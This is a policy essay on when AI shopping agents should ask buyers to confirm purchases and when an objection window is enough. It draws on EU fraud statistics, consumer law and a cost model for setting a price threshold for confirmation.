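The EBA and ECB publish fraud rates for several of the EU exemptions. For cards issued in the European Economic Area, the rates by value in 2024 were:

| Card payments without strong authentication | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in shops | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Remote, low value | 0.10% | 0.11% |
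| Remote, risk analysis | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Remote, recurring | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| Remote, trusted payee | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The fraud rate for all card payments was 0.033% by value. The rate for small remote payments without authentication was about three times as high, but still only 11 cents per €100, or just over a cent on a €12 box of pods.

The missing authentication does not explain the whole difference. Remote payments attract more fraud than payments in shops because criminals can use stolen card details without having the card. Within the European Economic Area, card payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones, but for credit transfers the authenticated payments had the higher rate. The EBA and ECB explain that banks tend to authenticate the larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts. Comparing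 purchases above and below a value threshold raises the same problem, because expensive purchases differ from cheap ones in more than the procedure.

The low fraud rate for trusted payees is encouraging for a household that always buys its pods from the same shop. The rate for recurring payments is less encouraging. A customer has to authenticate the series when it starts, but the later payments still had more fraud than one-off small payments, so a single approval at the start is apparently not enough to make them safe.

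British figures are similar in scale. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) cites an estimate of 1.3p of fraud per £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. Contactless fraud came to £41.5 million in 2023, out of £708.7 million of unauthorised fraud, and has since risen to £46.8 million, according to UK Finance figures reported by Computer Weekly.

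The FCA also estimated that fraud could rise by up to £31.3 million a year if providers raised the limits to £150 for one payment and £450 in total, according to Payment Expert (2025). That is about three-quarters of the 2023 total. The FCA called this a worst case because it assumes that firms and criminals would behave as they did in 2021.

### The right payer and the wrong purchase

Authentication establishes that the right person is paying, but not that they want what they are paying for. It still works as intended if an agent books a $900 flight for the wrong day and the buyer approves the payment with a fingerprint.

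Fraudsters already get around payment authentication by persuading people to send money themselves. Such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of credit transfer fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent, but that new measures are needed to stop fraudsters from manipulating payers. The EBA and ECB also acknowledge that a payer may not have authorised a payment even if it was validly authenticated.

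One EU authentication requirement comes close to a purchase confirmation. For remote payments, the provider has to show the payer the amount and the payee, and the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee. If the price of a flight rises from $900 to $950, the buyer has to authenticate again, but the code remains valid if only the date changes. A purchasing agent could use the same technique, but it would also have to tie the approval to the date and the other details that matter to the buyer.

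The exemptions for small payments also assume that a person has already decided to buy. Someone who taps a card for a coffee has already chosen it, so the exemption only spares them entering a PIN. But when an agent buys the coffee, skipping the check could mean that no person has considered the purchase. India's rules are the better model for agents because they cover payments made while the customer is doing something else, and they use a notice in place of the customer's decision.

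But even in India, the customer has approved the mandate and authenticated the first payment, whereas an agent that searches the whole market may order from a shop the buyer has never heard of. The Indian rule is therefore a strong precedent for repeat orders, such as coffee pods, but a much weaker one for a first purchase from a new seller.

The amounts do not transfer easily either. EU providers lose the risk-analysis exemption for cards if fraud stays above 0.13%. If an agent got one order in a hundred wrong, and those orders were of average value, its error rate would be nearly eight times as high. Visa's tests suggest that errors in complicated purchases could be far more common than that. But a fraud victim gets nothing for the money, whereas someone who receives the wrong coffee pods can often use or return them. Banks must also normally refund unauthorised payments, which makes a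 high limit less risky for customers, but an agent's mistake may not qualify for a refund.

The running limits could be more useful to purchasing agents than the amounts. If an agent that buys unless the customer objects had to ask for confirmation after every five purchases without a response, its supplier would find out whether anyone was still reading the notices. A household happy with its pods would have to answer once every few months, and if nobody answered, the orders would stop.

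## Measuring a contract's value and choosing what to confirm at any price

A rule that requires confirmation above $100 is incomplete unless it defines what counts towards the $100. The European proposals don't explain how to calculate the amount. Busch would require confirmation above "a certain transaction value". Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, suggest that consumers might get a right to speak to a human employee only for contracts above "a certain financial volume". The two phrases could lead to very different results. For a plan that costs $9.99 a month and has a 12-month minimum term, the first transaction is $9.99, but the buyer has committed to $119.88.

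### Four ways to measure value

The displayed price is the easiest figure to use because the agent has it as soon as it finds the product, but it is often lower than the total. A $94 jacket with $8.50 delivery costs $102.50, so an agent that used only the displayed price would apply the wrong procedure. Mandatory fees that appear during checkout widen the gap, and BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asks lawmakers to ban them.

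The total with tax, delivery and fees is a better measure, and EU law makes it fairly easy to find. The *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)* requires online traders to show it directly before the consumer orders, and the consumer does not have to pay any extra charge that the trader failed to disclose. The agent should therefore compare the final total at checkout with the threshold.

Some contracts have no final price when they are made. A plumber who charges by the hour, for example, may only be able to explain how the bill will be calculated. An agent can't know whether that bill will exceed $100, so it should ask for confirmation unless the plumber has agreed a maximum. A $45 car hire with an $800 deposit should count as $845, because the buyer may not get all of the deposit back. Games may price items in coins, and an agent would need their real-money value to apply a threshold in dollars.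 The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require traders to show that value for items that players buy with paid-for virtual currency, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

To find the full commitment of a subscription, the agent has to multiply the monthly price by the minimum term. Under the directive, the "total price" of a subscription is the cost per billing period, or per month if the rate is fixed, and the trader states the minimum duration separately. A threshold that used this legal total price would treat the $9.99 plan as a $9.99 purchase.

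The last measure is the total value of related orders. The directive sets a small precedent for this. It lets EU countries exempt contracts made away from business premises, such as doorstep sales, if they cost no more than €50. Under its preamble, when a consumer makes several related contracts at the same time, their total cost counts towards the limit. An agent can easily place related orders days apart, so it needs to add them up over a period.

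The table applies the four measures to three purchases. The trial is free for 14 days and then costs $14.99 a month until the buyer cancels. None of the purchases has delivery charges or fees.

| Purchase | Price shown | Total at checkout | Commitment over the minimum term | Related orders in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.99 monthly plan, 12-month minimum | $9.99 | $9.99 | $119.88 | $9.99 |
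| $180 basket split into two $90 orders | $90 | $90 | $90 | $180 |
| Free trial that turns into a paid plan | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a threshold of $100, the first two measures would let all three purchases go ahead unless the buyer objects. The third measure would require confirmation only for the monthly plan, and the fourth only for the basket. None would require it for the trial, because the buyer can cancel before paying anything.

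### Counting the cost of doing nothing

A single counting rule can deal with all three cases:

1. The agent works out what the buyer would pay over the next 12 months if they did nothing after the order, including tax, delivery, mandatory fees and deposits. If the minimum term is longer than 12 months, it counts the whole term.
2. It adds any unconfirmed orders that follow from the same instruction or go to the same seller, if it placed them less than seven days ago or already plans to place them.
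3. If the sum is above the threshold, it asks for confirmation.

The monthly plan then counts as $119.88 and the basket as $180. The trial counts as $179.88, because a buyer who forgot about it would make 12 payments in the first year.

Including planned orders matters for the basket because, if the agent counted only past orders, the first $90 order would go through unless the buyer objected, and only the second would need confirmation. If the orders were for a cot and then its mattress, a buyer who refused the second would be left with a cot and no mattress.

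The rule counts what the buyer would pay by doing nothing, because subscriptions tend to become expensive through inaction. Busch and colleagues point to research on inattention and inertia, including people who keep paying for a gym they no longer visit. They consider the risk higher for services and digital content than for weekly or monthly deliveries of goods, since each delivery reminds the buyer of the contract. A designer could count fewer months for physical deliveries, but the gain seems too small to justify a second formula. The choice of 12 months is somewhat arbitrary. With a threshold of $100, any open-ended plan above $8.33 a month needs confirmation. Counting six months would raise that figure to $16.67.

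How a trial counts depends on how it ends. *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription* (Nordqvist, 2026) contrasts a company that takes card details on the first day and charges automatically with one that stops the paid features until the customer reviews the price and chooses to continue. The first trial counts as $179.88, and the second counts as nothing, since the buyer confirms at the end if they want the paid plan. Article 20 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require this active acceptance. The agent should not accept without asking the buyer, because accepting starts a contract worth $179.88. The rule also treats a trial that costs one euro much like a free one, so a company gains nothing by charging it.

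A German judgment gives some support for counting a payment that may never fall due towards a contract's value. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the Federal Court of Justice held on 9 October 2025 that a brokerage contract can oblige a consumer to pay even though the commission is due only if the main contract goes ahead. The case concerned the German rules on order buttons, so it is only an analogy.

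Renewals differ from new contracts because the buyer has already confirmed the contract and, as with India's insurance premiums, could lose cover by overlooking a request to confirm it again. Busch and colleagues therefore think lawmakers should consider requiring active acceptance only for free trials, if at all. The Commission's proposal also treats free trials and renewals separately, with reminders for automatic extensions. If the terms are unchanged, a purchasing agent can reasonably renew a contract unless the buyer objects, even above the threshold. If the price rises, the agent should treat the renewal as a new contract.

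### Extra requests

In each of the three worked cases, the counting rule produces one more confirmation request than a rule based on the price shown. It also produces some requests that buyers will find unnecessary. Someone who wants a $12 streaming service for one month would have to confirm a purchase that counts as $144. The agent can avoid this by switching off renewal when it signs up, so that the plan counts as $12. A buyer who orders $60 of paint and then $55 of light bulbs from the same shop within a week would also get a request, even though the orders are unrelated.

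If a household starts four subscriptions a year that count as more than $100, and has one such week a month, the rule adds 16 requests a year.

A running total of all unconfirmed orders, like the counters EU payment providers use, would be simpler but would interrupt the household more often. If the agent placed twelve $25 orders a month, every fifth order would take the total above $100, which would mean about 29 confirmation requests a year. Adding up only related orders is better for most households. It misses small purchases that accumulate slowly, but a monthly spending cap can limit those.

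### Purchases the buyer cannot undo

A contract's value, even when calculated perfectly, is a poor measure of loss if the buyer can get the money back. If an agent bought a $300 coat in the wrong size from a shop the household has used for years, an EU buyer could withdraw and would lose only the return postage, any surcharge for express delivery, and some of the price if they had worn the coat. A non-refundable $60 hotel room booked for the wrong weekend is the riskier purchase, because the buyer loses the full $60.

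The loss can also exceed the price. A buyer with a $45 train ticket for the wrong day might have to pay $160 for another ticket at the station, or miss a job interview. A buyer who orders the wrong washing machine part on final sale has to pay again for the right one and wait longer for a working machine. Bulky goods can be expensive to return even when the buyer is allowed to return them. A $90 wardrobe might cost $70 to send back.

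In the EU, an agent can often find out before ordering whether a purchase is reversible. The directive requires traders to disclose when there is no right of withdrawal and to state the cost of returning goods that are unsuitable for the post. Online marketplaces must also disclose whether a seller is a trader. If the seller is a private individual, EU consumer rights do not apply, so the buyer of an $80 second-hand phone may be unable to return it.

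The exclusions from the right of withdrawal are too broad to use as a list of purchases that need confirmation, because the agent would have to ask about every carton of milk. A better rule would require confirmation the first time the agent buys a particular kind of non-refundable goods from a seller. After that, milk from the usual supermarket would go ahead unless the user objects. Bookings for a specific date should need confirmation every time, because the agent can get the date wrong as easily on the tenth trip as on the first.

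### Credit, medicines and age limits

An agent that buys $90 headphones in instalments commits the buyer to a loan as well as a purchase. The counting rule includes the interest but cannot include late fees, which depend on whether the buyer misses a payment. Several such loans can add up to more than the buyer can repay, even if each one is small. New borrowing should therefore need confirmation at any price. This does not apply to paying with a credit card the buyer already has. A refundable $400 order on that card costs no interest if the buyer pays the bill in full each month.

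Medicines can cause physical harm whatever their price. An $8 pack of painkillers might be dangerous when taken with a prescription drug the agent doesn't know about, while $180 of contact lenses in the strength the buyer has worn for years carries little risk. Confirmation makes sense for the first purchase of a medicine or supplement, or when the dose changes.

Age-restricted goods do not need confirmation at every price, even though a $10 bottle of spirits can do a 14-year-old a great deal of harm. A tap on a phone does not prove the age of the person who tapped, so the seller or courier has to check it, and parents need separate controls on a child's account. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require such controls in products aimed at minors, where virtual currencies would stay off by default until a parent approved them. An extra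 confirmation achieves very little for an adult who buys wine with the weekly shopping, and a $200 case of wine should need one only because of its price.

### Unfamiliar sellers and low prices

A household that orders $15 of coffee pods from an unknown website may lose more than $15, because the site might misuse the payment details or start a recurring charge. A right to a refund is also worth little if the seller ignores it.

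Some tricks that would not work on people can fool agents. Busch describes images altered in ways humans cannot see, so that an agent misreads them, and hidden instructions that can hijack an agent's behaviour. A dishonest trader using such methods would have reason to keep the price below the confirmation threshold. The supplier warnings in the European Law Institute's model rules would not help against a new shop with no record.

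The first order from any seller should therefore need confirmation. Once that order has arrived as described, the agent can treat the seller as familiar. A refundable $400 order from a shop that has delivered reliably for years is much safer than the $15 order of pods.

An unexplained low price can be a warning sign too. If a coat costs $200 everywhere else and $40 in one shop, it may be counterfeit, or the listing may be for only the detachable hood. The low price also takes the order below the threshold, so the buyer has less say just when a second look would be useful. An agent could compare the price with the lowest of the past 30 days, the benchmark that BEUC wants for advertised price comparisons. But genuine sales are common, and confirming each one would be tiresome. The buyer risks little at a familiar shop that gives refunds, and the agent has to ask anyway if the shop is unfamiliar,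 so it need only mention the unusual price in its notice.

### Which categories to keep

Every added category makes the rule harder to remember. The agent applies the rule, but buyers still need a rough idea of when it will ask for confirmation, because someone who wrongly expects a request may ignore a notice and end up with the purchase. Forgetting an exemption for large orders is therefore worse than forgetting that medicines need confirmation, since it can lead to an unwanted large order rather than just a surprising question.

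Extra confirmations take time and add to approval fatigue. A category of contract should require confirmation at any price only if its counted value can seriously understate the loss and no other part of the system handles the problem better. Continuing obligations don't qualify because the counting rule already covers them. Age-restricted purchases don't qualify because they need an age check instead, and unusual prices don't because they can be flagged in the notice.

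That leaves new borrowing, new medicines, and purchases with no realistic chance of a refund, including first orders from unfamiliar sellers, to confirm at any price. A buyer could remember the rule as "ask me if it's over $100, if I may not get my money back, if I'd be borrowing, or if it's a new medicine".

At least one EU rule already combines a contract's value with its type. The directive allows lighter paperwork for repairs of up to €200 that the consumer has requested, provided both sides perform the contract immediately. The table below also combines value and type to guide purchasing agents. An agent should use the first row that fits.

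| Purchase | Counted value up to $100 | Counted value above $100 |
|---|---|---|
| New borrowing, or a medicine or dose the buyer has not ordered before | Confirmation | Confirmation |
| First order from a seller, first non-refundable purchase of its kind, or non-refundable booking for a date | Confirmation | Confirmation |
| Renewal of a confirmed contract on unchanged terms | Objection | Objection |
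| Refundable repeat of a confirmed order, no larger and no sooner than usual, if the buyer has allowed this | Objection | Objection |
| Anything else | Objection | Confirmation |

The usual $12 box of pods goes ahead unless the household objects. An order of forty boxes for $480 needs confirmation because it is much larger than usual. If the household tried eight new sellers a year, made six non-refundable bookings under $100 and bought two new medicines, the first two rows would add about 16 confirmation requests. With the 16 from the counting rule, the total would be about 32 a year, or fewer than three a month.

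The exemption for repeat orders should be off until the buyer turns it on, because it lets large purchases go ahead without the buyer's confirmation. Few people will look for it in a menu, judging by how rarely British cardholders change their contactless limit. The agent could instead offer it when, for example, the buyer approves the same $150 order of pet food for the third time.

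## Setting the amount above which the buyer must confirm

A designer needs a better reason to choose a threshold of $100 than that it is easy to remember. The buyer loses more from an unwanted purchase when its price is higher, so there may be a price above which confirmation is better overall than objection, despite the extra attention and delays. That price is a natural place for the threshold.

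The following model estimates it. It is an original illustration with invented values, and nobody has tested it on real purchases.

### A cost model

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Price of the purchase | Varies |
| p | Chance that the purchase is unwanted | 1% to 5% |
| L | Share of the price the buyer loses if an unwanted purchase goes through | 50% |
| c | Attention cost of a confirmation request | $0.14 |
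| o | Attention cost of a notice | $0.02 |
| a | Chance that the buyer reads a request in time | 80% |
| b | Chance that the buyer reads a notice in time | 80% |
| d | Chance that a buyer who reads the message spots an unwanted purchase | 90% |
| s | Share of the price the buyer loses when an unread request holds up a wanted purchase | 0.5% |

Under confirmation, the buyer always spends c in attention. If they don't read the request and they wanted the purchase, they also lose sv, perhaps because a fare goes up overnight. If they read the request but fail to notice that the purchase is unwanted, they lose Lv. An unwanted purchase with an unread request costs nothing more, since silence stops it. On average:

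Cost of confirmation = c + (1 − a)(1 − p)sv + ap(1 − d)Lv

Under objection, the buyer spends o in attention. An unwanted purchase goes through unless the buyer both reads the notice and spots the problem, which has a chance of bd:

Cost of objection = o + p(1 − bd)Lv

With p at 2%, a $50 purchase costs the buyer about 23 cents under confirmation and 16 cents under objection. For a $200 purchase, the figures are 50 cents and 58 cents, so confirmation is now cheaper. The threshold v* is the price at which the two costs are equal:

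v* = (c − o) / B, where B = pL[(1 − bd) − a(1 − d)] − (1 − a)(1 − p)s

B is the amount confirmation saves per dollar of price, after subtracting the cost of delays. If B is zero or less, objection is cheaper at every price, so no threshold exists.

| Chance that the purchase is unwanted | Saving per $100 of price | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.5 cents | $30 |
| 3% | 20.3 cents | $59 |
| 2% | 10.2 cents | $118 |
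| 1% | 0.1 cents | $12,000 |
| 0.5% | Negative | None |

### Why the threshold moves so much

In this example, the buyer is as likely to read a confirmation request as an objection notice. A buyer who reads either message stops the purchase if they spot a problem and otherwise lets it through. The procedures therefore lead to different outcomes only when the buyer doesn't read the message. Confirmation then blocks unwanted purchases but also holds up wanted ones.

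Suppose the purchases cost $100 each and nobody reads the messages. If 5% are unwanted, blocking the unwanted ones saves an average of $2.50 per purchase, while delays to the others cost 48 cents. If 1% are unwanted, the saving is 50 cents and the delays cost 49.5 cents. These almost cancel out, so at that rate a purchase has to cost $12,000 before confirmation is worth the extra attention, valued at 12 cents.

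The $12,000 figure is too sensitive to small changes in the assumptions to use as a threshold. If a delay cost 0.4% of the price instead of 0.5%, the same calculation would give $577.

A designer who is unsure whether p is 1% or 5% should average the two chances and use 3%, which gives a threshold of $59, because the expected costs rise in a straight line with p. Averaging the thresholds for 1% and 5%, $12,000 and $30, would wrongly give about $6,000. Guessing too low costs the buyer more than guessing too high. If the designer assumes 1% and the true figure is 5%, using objection for a $900 flight costs the buyer $3.53 more on average than confirmation would, while the opposite mistake costs 11 cents.

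The threshold also depends on how likely the buyer is to read each kind of message. If confirmation requests stayed on the buyer's phone until answered, a might rise to 95%. The threshold at p = 1% would then drop from $12,000 to $177, because few wanted purchases would be held up. If better notices raised b to 95% instead, the threshold at p = 5% would rise from $30 to $178, and at p = 2% there would be no threshold. A supplier with reliable notices can therefore justify a higher threshold than one whose notices are filed with advertisements.

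The 12 cents of extra attention equals about 22 seconds at $20 an hour, which may be too much for simple purchases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant, one at a time. They took an average of 142 seconds for all 18, or about eight seconds per decision, which is worth four cents at the same rate. If the extra attention were four cents instead of 12, the threshold would fall by two-thirds, to about $10 at p = 5% and $39 at 2%, because it is proportional to c − o. But these participants read short descriptions and had no money at stake, and checking the dates and baggage rules of a real flight takes longer.

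Participants also blocked only 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task. If all of those actions were mistakes, d would be about 60% rather than 90%, but some participants may have allowed the $12 travel insurance because they wanted it. Using 60% would not change the threshold, because d cancels out when a and b are equal.

### Large losses and different incomes

So far, the calculation has treated a $500 loss as ten times as bad as a $50 loss. For many households it is worse, because a large loss can mean missing the rent. One way to account for this is to count a loss of x dollars as x(1 + x/K), where K is the loss that counts as twice its dollar amount. With K at $500, a $50 loss counts as $55 and a $500 loss counts as $1,000. K might be $100 for a household with no savings and $5,000 for a wealthy one.

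| Chance that the purchase is unwanted | Proportional losses | K = $5,000 | K = $500 | K = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 | $30 | $29 | $26 |
| 2% | $118 | $115 | $99 | $70 |
| 1% | $12,000 | $1,047 | $341 | $154 |

The change hardly affects the low thresholds, but it removes the absurd one. It also ensures that there is always a threshold as long as some purchases are unwanted. Even at p = 0.5%, a household with a K of $500 should confirm purchases above about $1,190.

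Income matters most when the agent is fairly reliable. At p = 5%, the thresholds in all four columns differ by only a few dollars, so one threshold could serve everyone. At p = 1%, the poorest household needs a threshold about a seventh of the wealthy household's. The case for personal thresholds should therefore get stronger as agents improve.

### Different kinds of purchase

The chance of an error, the possible loss and the cost of a delay vary between products. All values in the table below are again invented, and losses are proportional.

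| Purchase | p | L | s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat order of coffee pods | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% | None |
| Clothes from a shop with cheap returns | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | $109 |
| First purchase of an appliance | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | $30 |
| Non-refundable flight, stable fare | 5% | 100% | 0.5% | $13 |
| Non-refundable flight, fare likely to rise | 5% | 100% | 5% | $240 |

Clothes have the highest chance of an error but a fairly high threshold, because returning them costs little. The flight's threshold rises from $13 to $240 only because waiting costs more.

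No single amount fits all five rows. But if the agent already asks the buyer to confirm every non-refundable booking and places routine repeat orders unless the buyer objects, the threshold only has to suit the remaining purchases. In this table, those are clothes and appliances, with thresholds between $30 and $109.

People's willingness to let an agent buy also depends on the category. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to imagine they were particular shoppers and judge what an agent could do without asking them. The participants chose automatic purchase in 50% of judgments about hotels but only 25% of those about fashion. They agreed most about whether a purchase was reversible, and least about price and how well a product matched the shopper's taste.

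### Tired buyers

The model treats each request separately, so it leaves out approval fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) gives an extreme example from medicine, using data in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous mammogram readings. If the buyer's chance of spotting an error fell by the same proportion, it would go from 90% to about 76%. If this decline affected only confirmation requests, the threshold at p = 5% would rise from $30 to $96, and at p = 2% there would be no threshold. If the buyer became equally careless about notices, the threshold would not change.

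Confirming purchases differs from reading mammograms, so fatigue probably affects buyers less than it affects radiologists. A higher threshold also means fewer requests, which should make the buyer somewhat more careful with each one. The best threshold therefore lies between the amount calculated for a single purchase and the higher amount calculated for a buyer who is always tired.

Another way to include fatigue is to add to each request's cost the later errors it causes the buyer to miss. Suppose a household confirms $5,000 of large purchases a year, of which 5% by value are unwanted, and each extra request lowers the chance of spotting an error by 0.1 percentage points. With the other values unchanged, each extra request then costs 10 cents in missed errors on top of the 12 cents of attention, and the threshold at p = 5% rises from $30 to $54.

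In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study a related problem, in which several agents ask questions of one person with limited time. They count the burdens of notifying, answering and waiting separately, and prove that no policy that treats each task in isolation is optimal. A price threshold is such a policy. It ignores how many other requests are already waiting, so it will sometimes interrupt the buyer at a bad moment.

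### Published methods and amounts

No one appears to have published a method for calculating a price threshold for consumer purchasing agents, or a specific amount backed by a calculation. Researchers have instead worked out how confident an agent should be before it acts without asking.

This work goes back to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described a Microsoft assistant that read emails and offered to schedule meetings. The assistant estimated how likely it was that the user wanted a meeting. Below one probability it did nothing, above a higher one it acted, and in between it asked the user. Horvitz derived both thresholds from the value of each possible outcome, but also let users set them directly.

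*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simpler formula for AI agents. The agent should ask a person when its chance of error is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error, which means asking whenever the price v is above c/(pL). If asking costs 12 cents and an error costs half the price, the threshold is $4.80 at p = 5%, $12 at 2% and $24 at 1%. These amounts are lower and vary much less than $30, $118 and $12,000, because the formula compares asking with acting without notifying the buyer. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that waiting costs nothing. Such low thresholds would be reasonable for an agent with no objection procedure.

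*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also allows for mistakes by the reviewer. If the agent's confidence just before finishing a task is below the reviewer's reliability minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error, it should ask the reviewer. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) places checks within a long task to minimise the user's time, without considering money.

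An agent could apply such a formula to each purchase using its own estimate of p, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that most of the eight models they tested overestimated their accuracy. A supplier should therefore take p from records of past purchases, at least until agents estimate it more accurately.

The amounts in papers about business purchasing are only examples. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes an agent that sends a $45,000 order to a manager because it exceeds a $10,000 limit. A sample expense procedure in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) uses a $250 threshold. Under official guidance in Singapore, organisations should define checkpoints where a human must approve an agent's actions, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Fintech News Singapore reports that this applies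 especially to irreversible actions such as payments.

### A fixed legal amount

A threshold set by law would protect people who never open their settings and stop suppliers from raising the amount to sell more. A shop could also check every order against the same threshold.

The drawback is that the amount would become outdated. The UK's contactless limit was £10 in 2007 and rose to £45 in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Contactless payment limit removal will happen overnight, but change won't*. Linklaters reports that before the regulator abolished the later £100 limit, it considered raising it to £200 or more, partly because of the cost of living. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* lists inflation and new technology among the reasons for letting banks choose their own limits.

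For purchasing agents, better technology could affect the threshold more than inflation does. If p fell from 5% to 2%, the threshold in the model would rise from $30 to $118 even with stable prices. A law that fixed the amount for today's agents might soon require many unnecessary confirmation requests.

### A supplier's default

The agent's supplier can best estimate p and update the threshold, because it can see how often buyers cancel, return or complain about each kind of purchase. The supplier's default threshold matters more than the other options because few buyers will change it.

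But the supplier may gain from a high default. Suppose it earns a 3% commission on each sale, and a quarter of the wanted purchases that confirmation holds up never happen. On a $200 purchase with p at 2%, an objection rule would earn the supplier about 32 cents more than a confirmation rule, though in the model it leaves the buyer eight cents worse off. Nearly all of the supplier's gain comes from wanted purchases that would otherwise lapse, so it could sincerely believe that a high threshold helps its customers. Buyers whose time is unusually valuable also gain from a high default, and so do sellers, because more orders go through.

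A company can also benefit from requiring confirmation. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has banned agents from completing purchases in those shops without a human's approval, according to EMARKETER. About three-quarters of its 2024 revenue came from its checkout and other services for merchants, which outside agents could replace. In Shopify's own shopping app, Shop, the user's agent prepares the checkout but the user pays unless they change a setting, so the default threshold is in effect zero.

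UK banks have a reason to keep contactless limits moderate because they must refund unauthorised payments, as Vixio's *UK Poised To Scrap Fixed Contactless Card Limits* points out. They must also consider the effect on vulnerable customers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The supplier of an automated purchasing agent has less reason to be careful if it doesn't pay for unwanted purchases.

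### The buyer's own figure

Buyers know better than anyone else how much they can afford to lose, but surveys give very different pictures of what they would choose:

- YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans with Visa. Of those likely to use a shopping agent, 81% would not let it spend more than $100 without authorisation, and 67% would use human review above a threshold.
- In an Exploding Topics survey of 1,009 Americans, the most common limit for fully autonomous purchases was $0, according to TechWyse's *77% of US Consumers Now Use AI to Shop*.
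- British consumers would trust agents with £149.12 on average, in a poll by the MACH Alliance, a technology industry group. But only 9% were comfortable with an agent completing a payment by itself, IT Brief UK reports.
- In another US survey, 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

The average of £149.12 is a poor guide to a default, since a few people with very high limits can raise it. More importantly, these surveys are about purchases without approval, not purchases where the buyer gets notice and a chance to object, so people might accept a higher threshold than their answers imply.

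Buyers who write their own rules may choose to be asked about every purchase. Yan asked 35 participants to set a spending rule, and 31 chose "ask". When the assistant proposed a $25 airport lounge pass outside its task, 19 of the 31 approved it. Participants could not choose an amount, so some might have preferred a threshold to being asked every time.

An agent could instead learn the threshold from the buyer's answers. After 30 to 40 of a person's own judgments, Shimizu and colleagues predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. The method did not transfer between fashion and hotels, so a buyer would have to answer dozens of questions for each category. The buyer would also find it hard to remember a boundary that depends on several factors.

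The agent should have the amount as an explicit number, whoever chooses it. When Shimizu and colleagues told 16 models to buy fairly freely, the models bought in 91% to 99% of otherwise favourable cases at any price up to the shopper's stated ceiling, but almost never above it. A vague instruction to be careful with expensive products would probably not have the same effect.

### A share of usual spending

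The threshold could be 5% of what the buyer normally spends in a month. Someone who spends $600 would confirm purchases above $30, and someone who spends $8,000 would confirm those above $400. The amount would also rise with inflation. The UK's contactless reform is a loose precedent. According to Linklaters, it allows banks to consider a payer's normal payment behaviour when deciding whether a payment is low-risk.

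In the model, a fixed share is exactly right if a buyer who spends twice as much also values their time twice as highly and has twice the K. If only K doubles, the threshold should rise but not double. At p = 2%, for example, multiplying K by 50 raises the threshold only from $70 to $115.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of what someone can afford. A person running up debts would get a higher threshold just when they need more protection. Unwanted purchases by the agent would also raise the threshold, unless the calculation counted only purchases the buyer made or confirmed. New users have no spending history, and only half of the likely users in YouGov's survey were willing to share theirs. A threshold that changed every month would be hard to remember, so the supplier should round it and update it perhaps once a year.

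### Choosing a default

The most practical arrangement is probably for the supplier to set a default threshold that the buyer can change, with a legal maximum for the default. The supplier could adjust the default as agents improve, and the maximum would stop a supplier from setting it at $1,000 to earn more commission. Buyers who want a higher threshold could still choose one. A threshold based on a percentage of usual spending would be a useful option for buyers who are happy to share their data.

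If 2% to 3% of purchases are unwanted and K is $500, the model gives a threshold between $55 and $99. A starting default of about $75 would therefore be reasonable for purchases the buyer can return. The supplier should replace this default once its own records show how often buyers regret the agent's purchases.

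## Running a confirmation request and an objection window

A $75 threshold determines which procedure applies to a purchase, but it does not help a buyer who approves a flight without seeing the date or who is asleep when the notice of an order arrives.

### What a confirmation request should show

The request has to contain whatever might make the buyer refuse. For the $900 flight, it could look like this:

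| Part of the request | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Lisbon, 14 to 21 May, one adult, cabin bag only | Wrong week, or no room for a suitcase |
| Seller | An airline the buyer has used twice | A reseller with a similar name |
| Total | $900 with taxes and seat fee | A fee that appeared at checkout |
| Return terms | No refund, date change for $120 | The buyer expected to be able to cancel |
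| Reason for asking | Above $75 and non-refundable | Settings that differ from what the buyer remembers |

The European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive* (2011) has a similar list for small screens, most of which can fit in a phone notification. Under Article 8(4), a trader with limited space must still show the main characteristics of the goods or services, the trader's identity, the total price, the right of withdrawal, and how long the contract lasts and how to end it.

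The request should also separate what the buyer asked for from what the agent has added. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. If the agent adds $12 of travel insurance to the flight, the insurance needs its own line and tick box, because a single "Yes" to $912 doesn't show whether the buyer wanted it.

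The details shown to the buyer should come from the seller's checkout. An agent that has misunderstood the return terms will repeat the mistake in its summary, and the buyer will approve the purchase on that basis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that human approval is a meaningful safeguard only if the person can "independently see into the loop".

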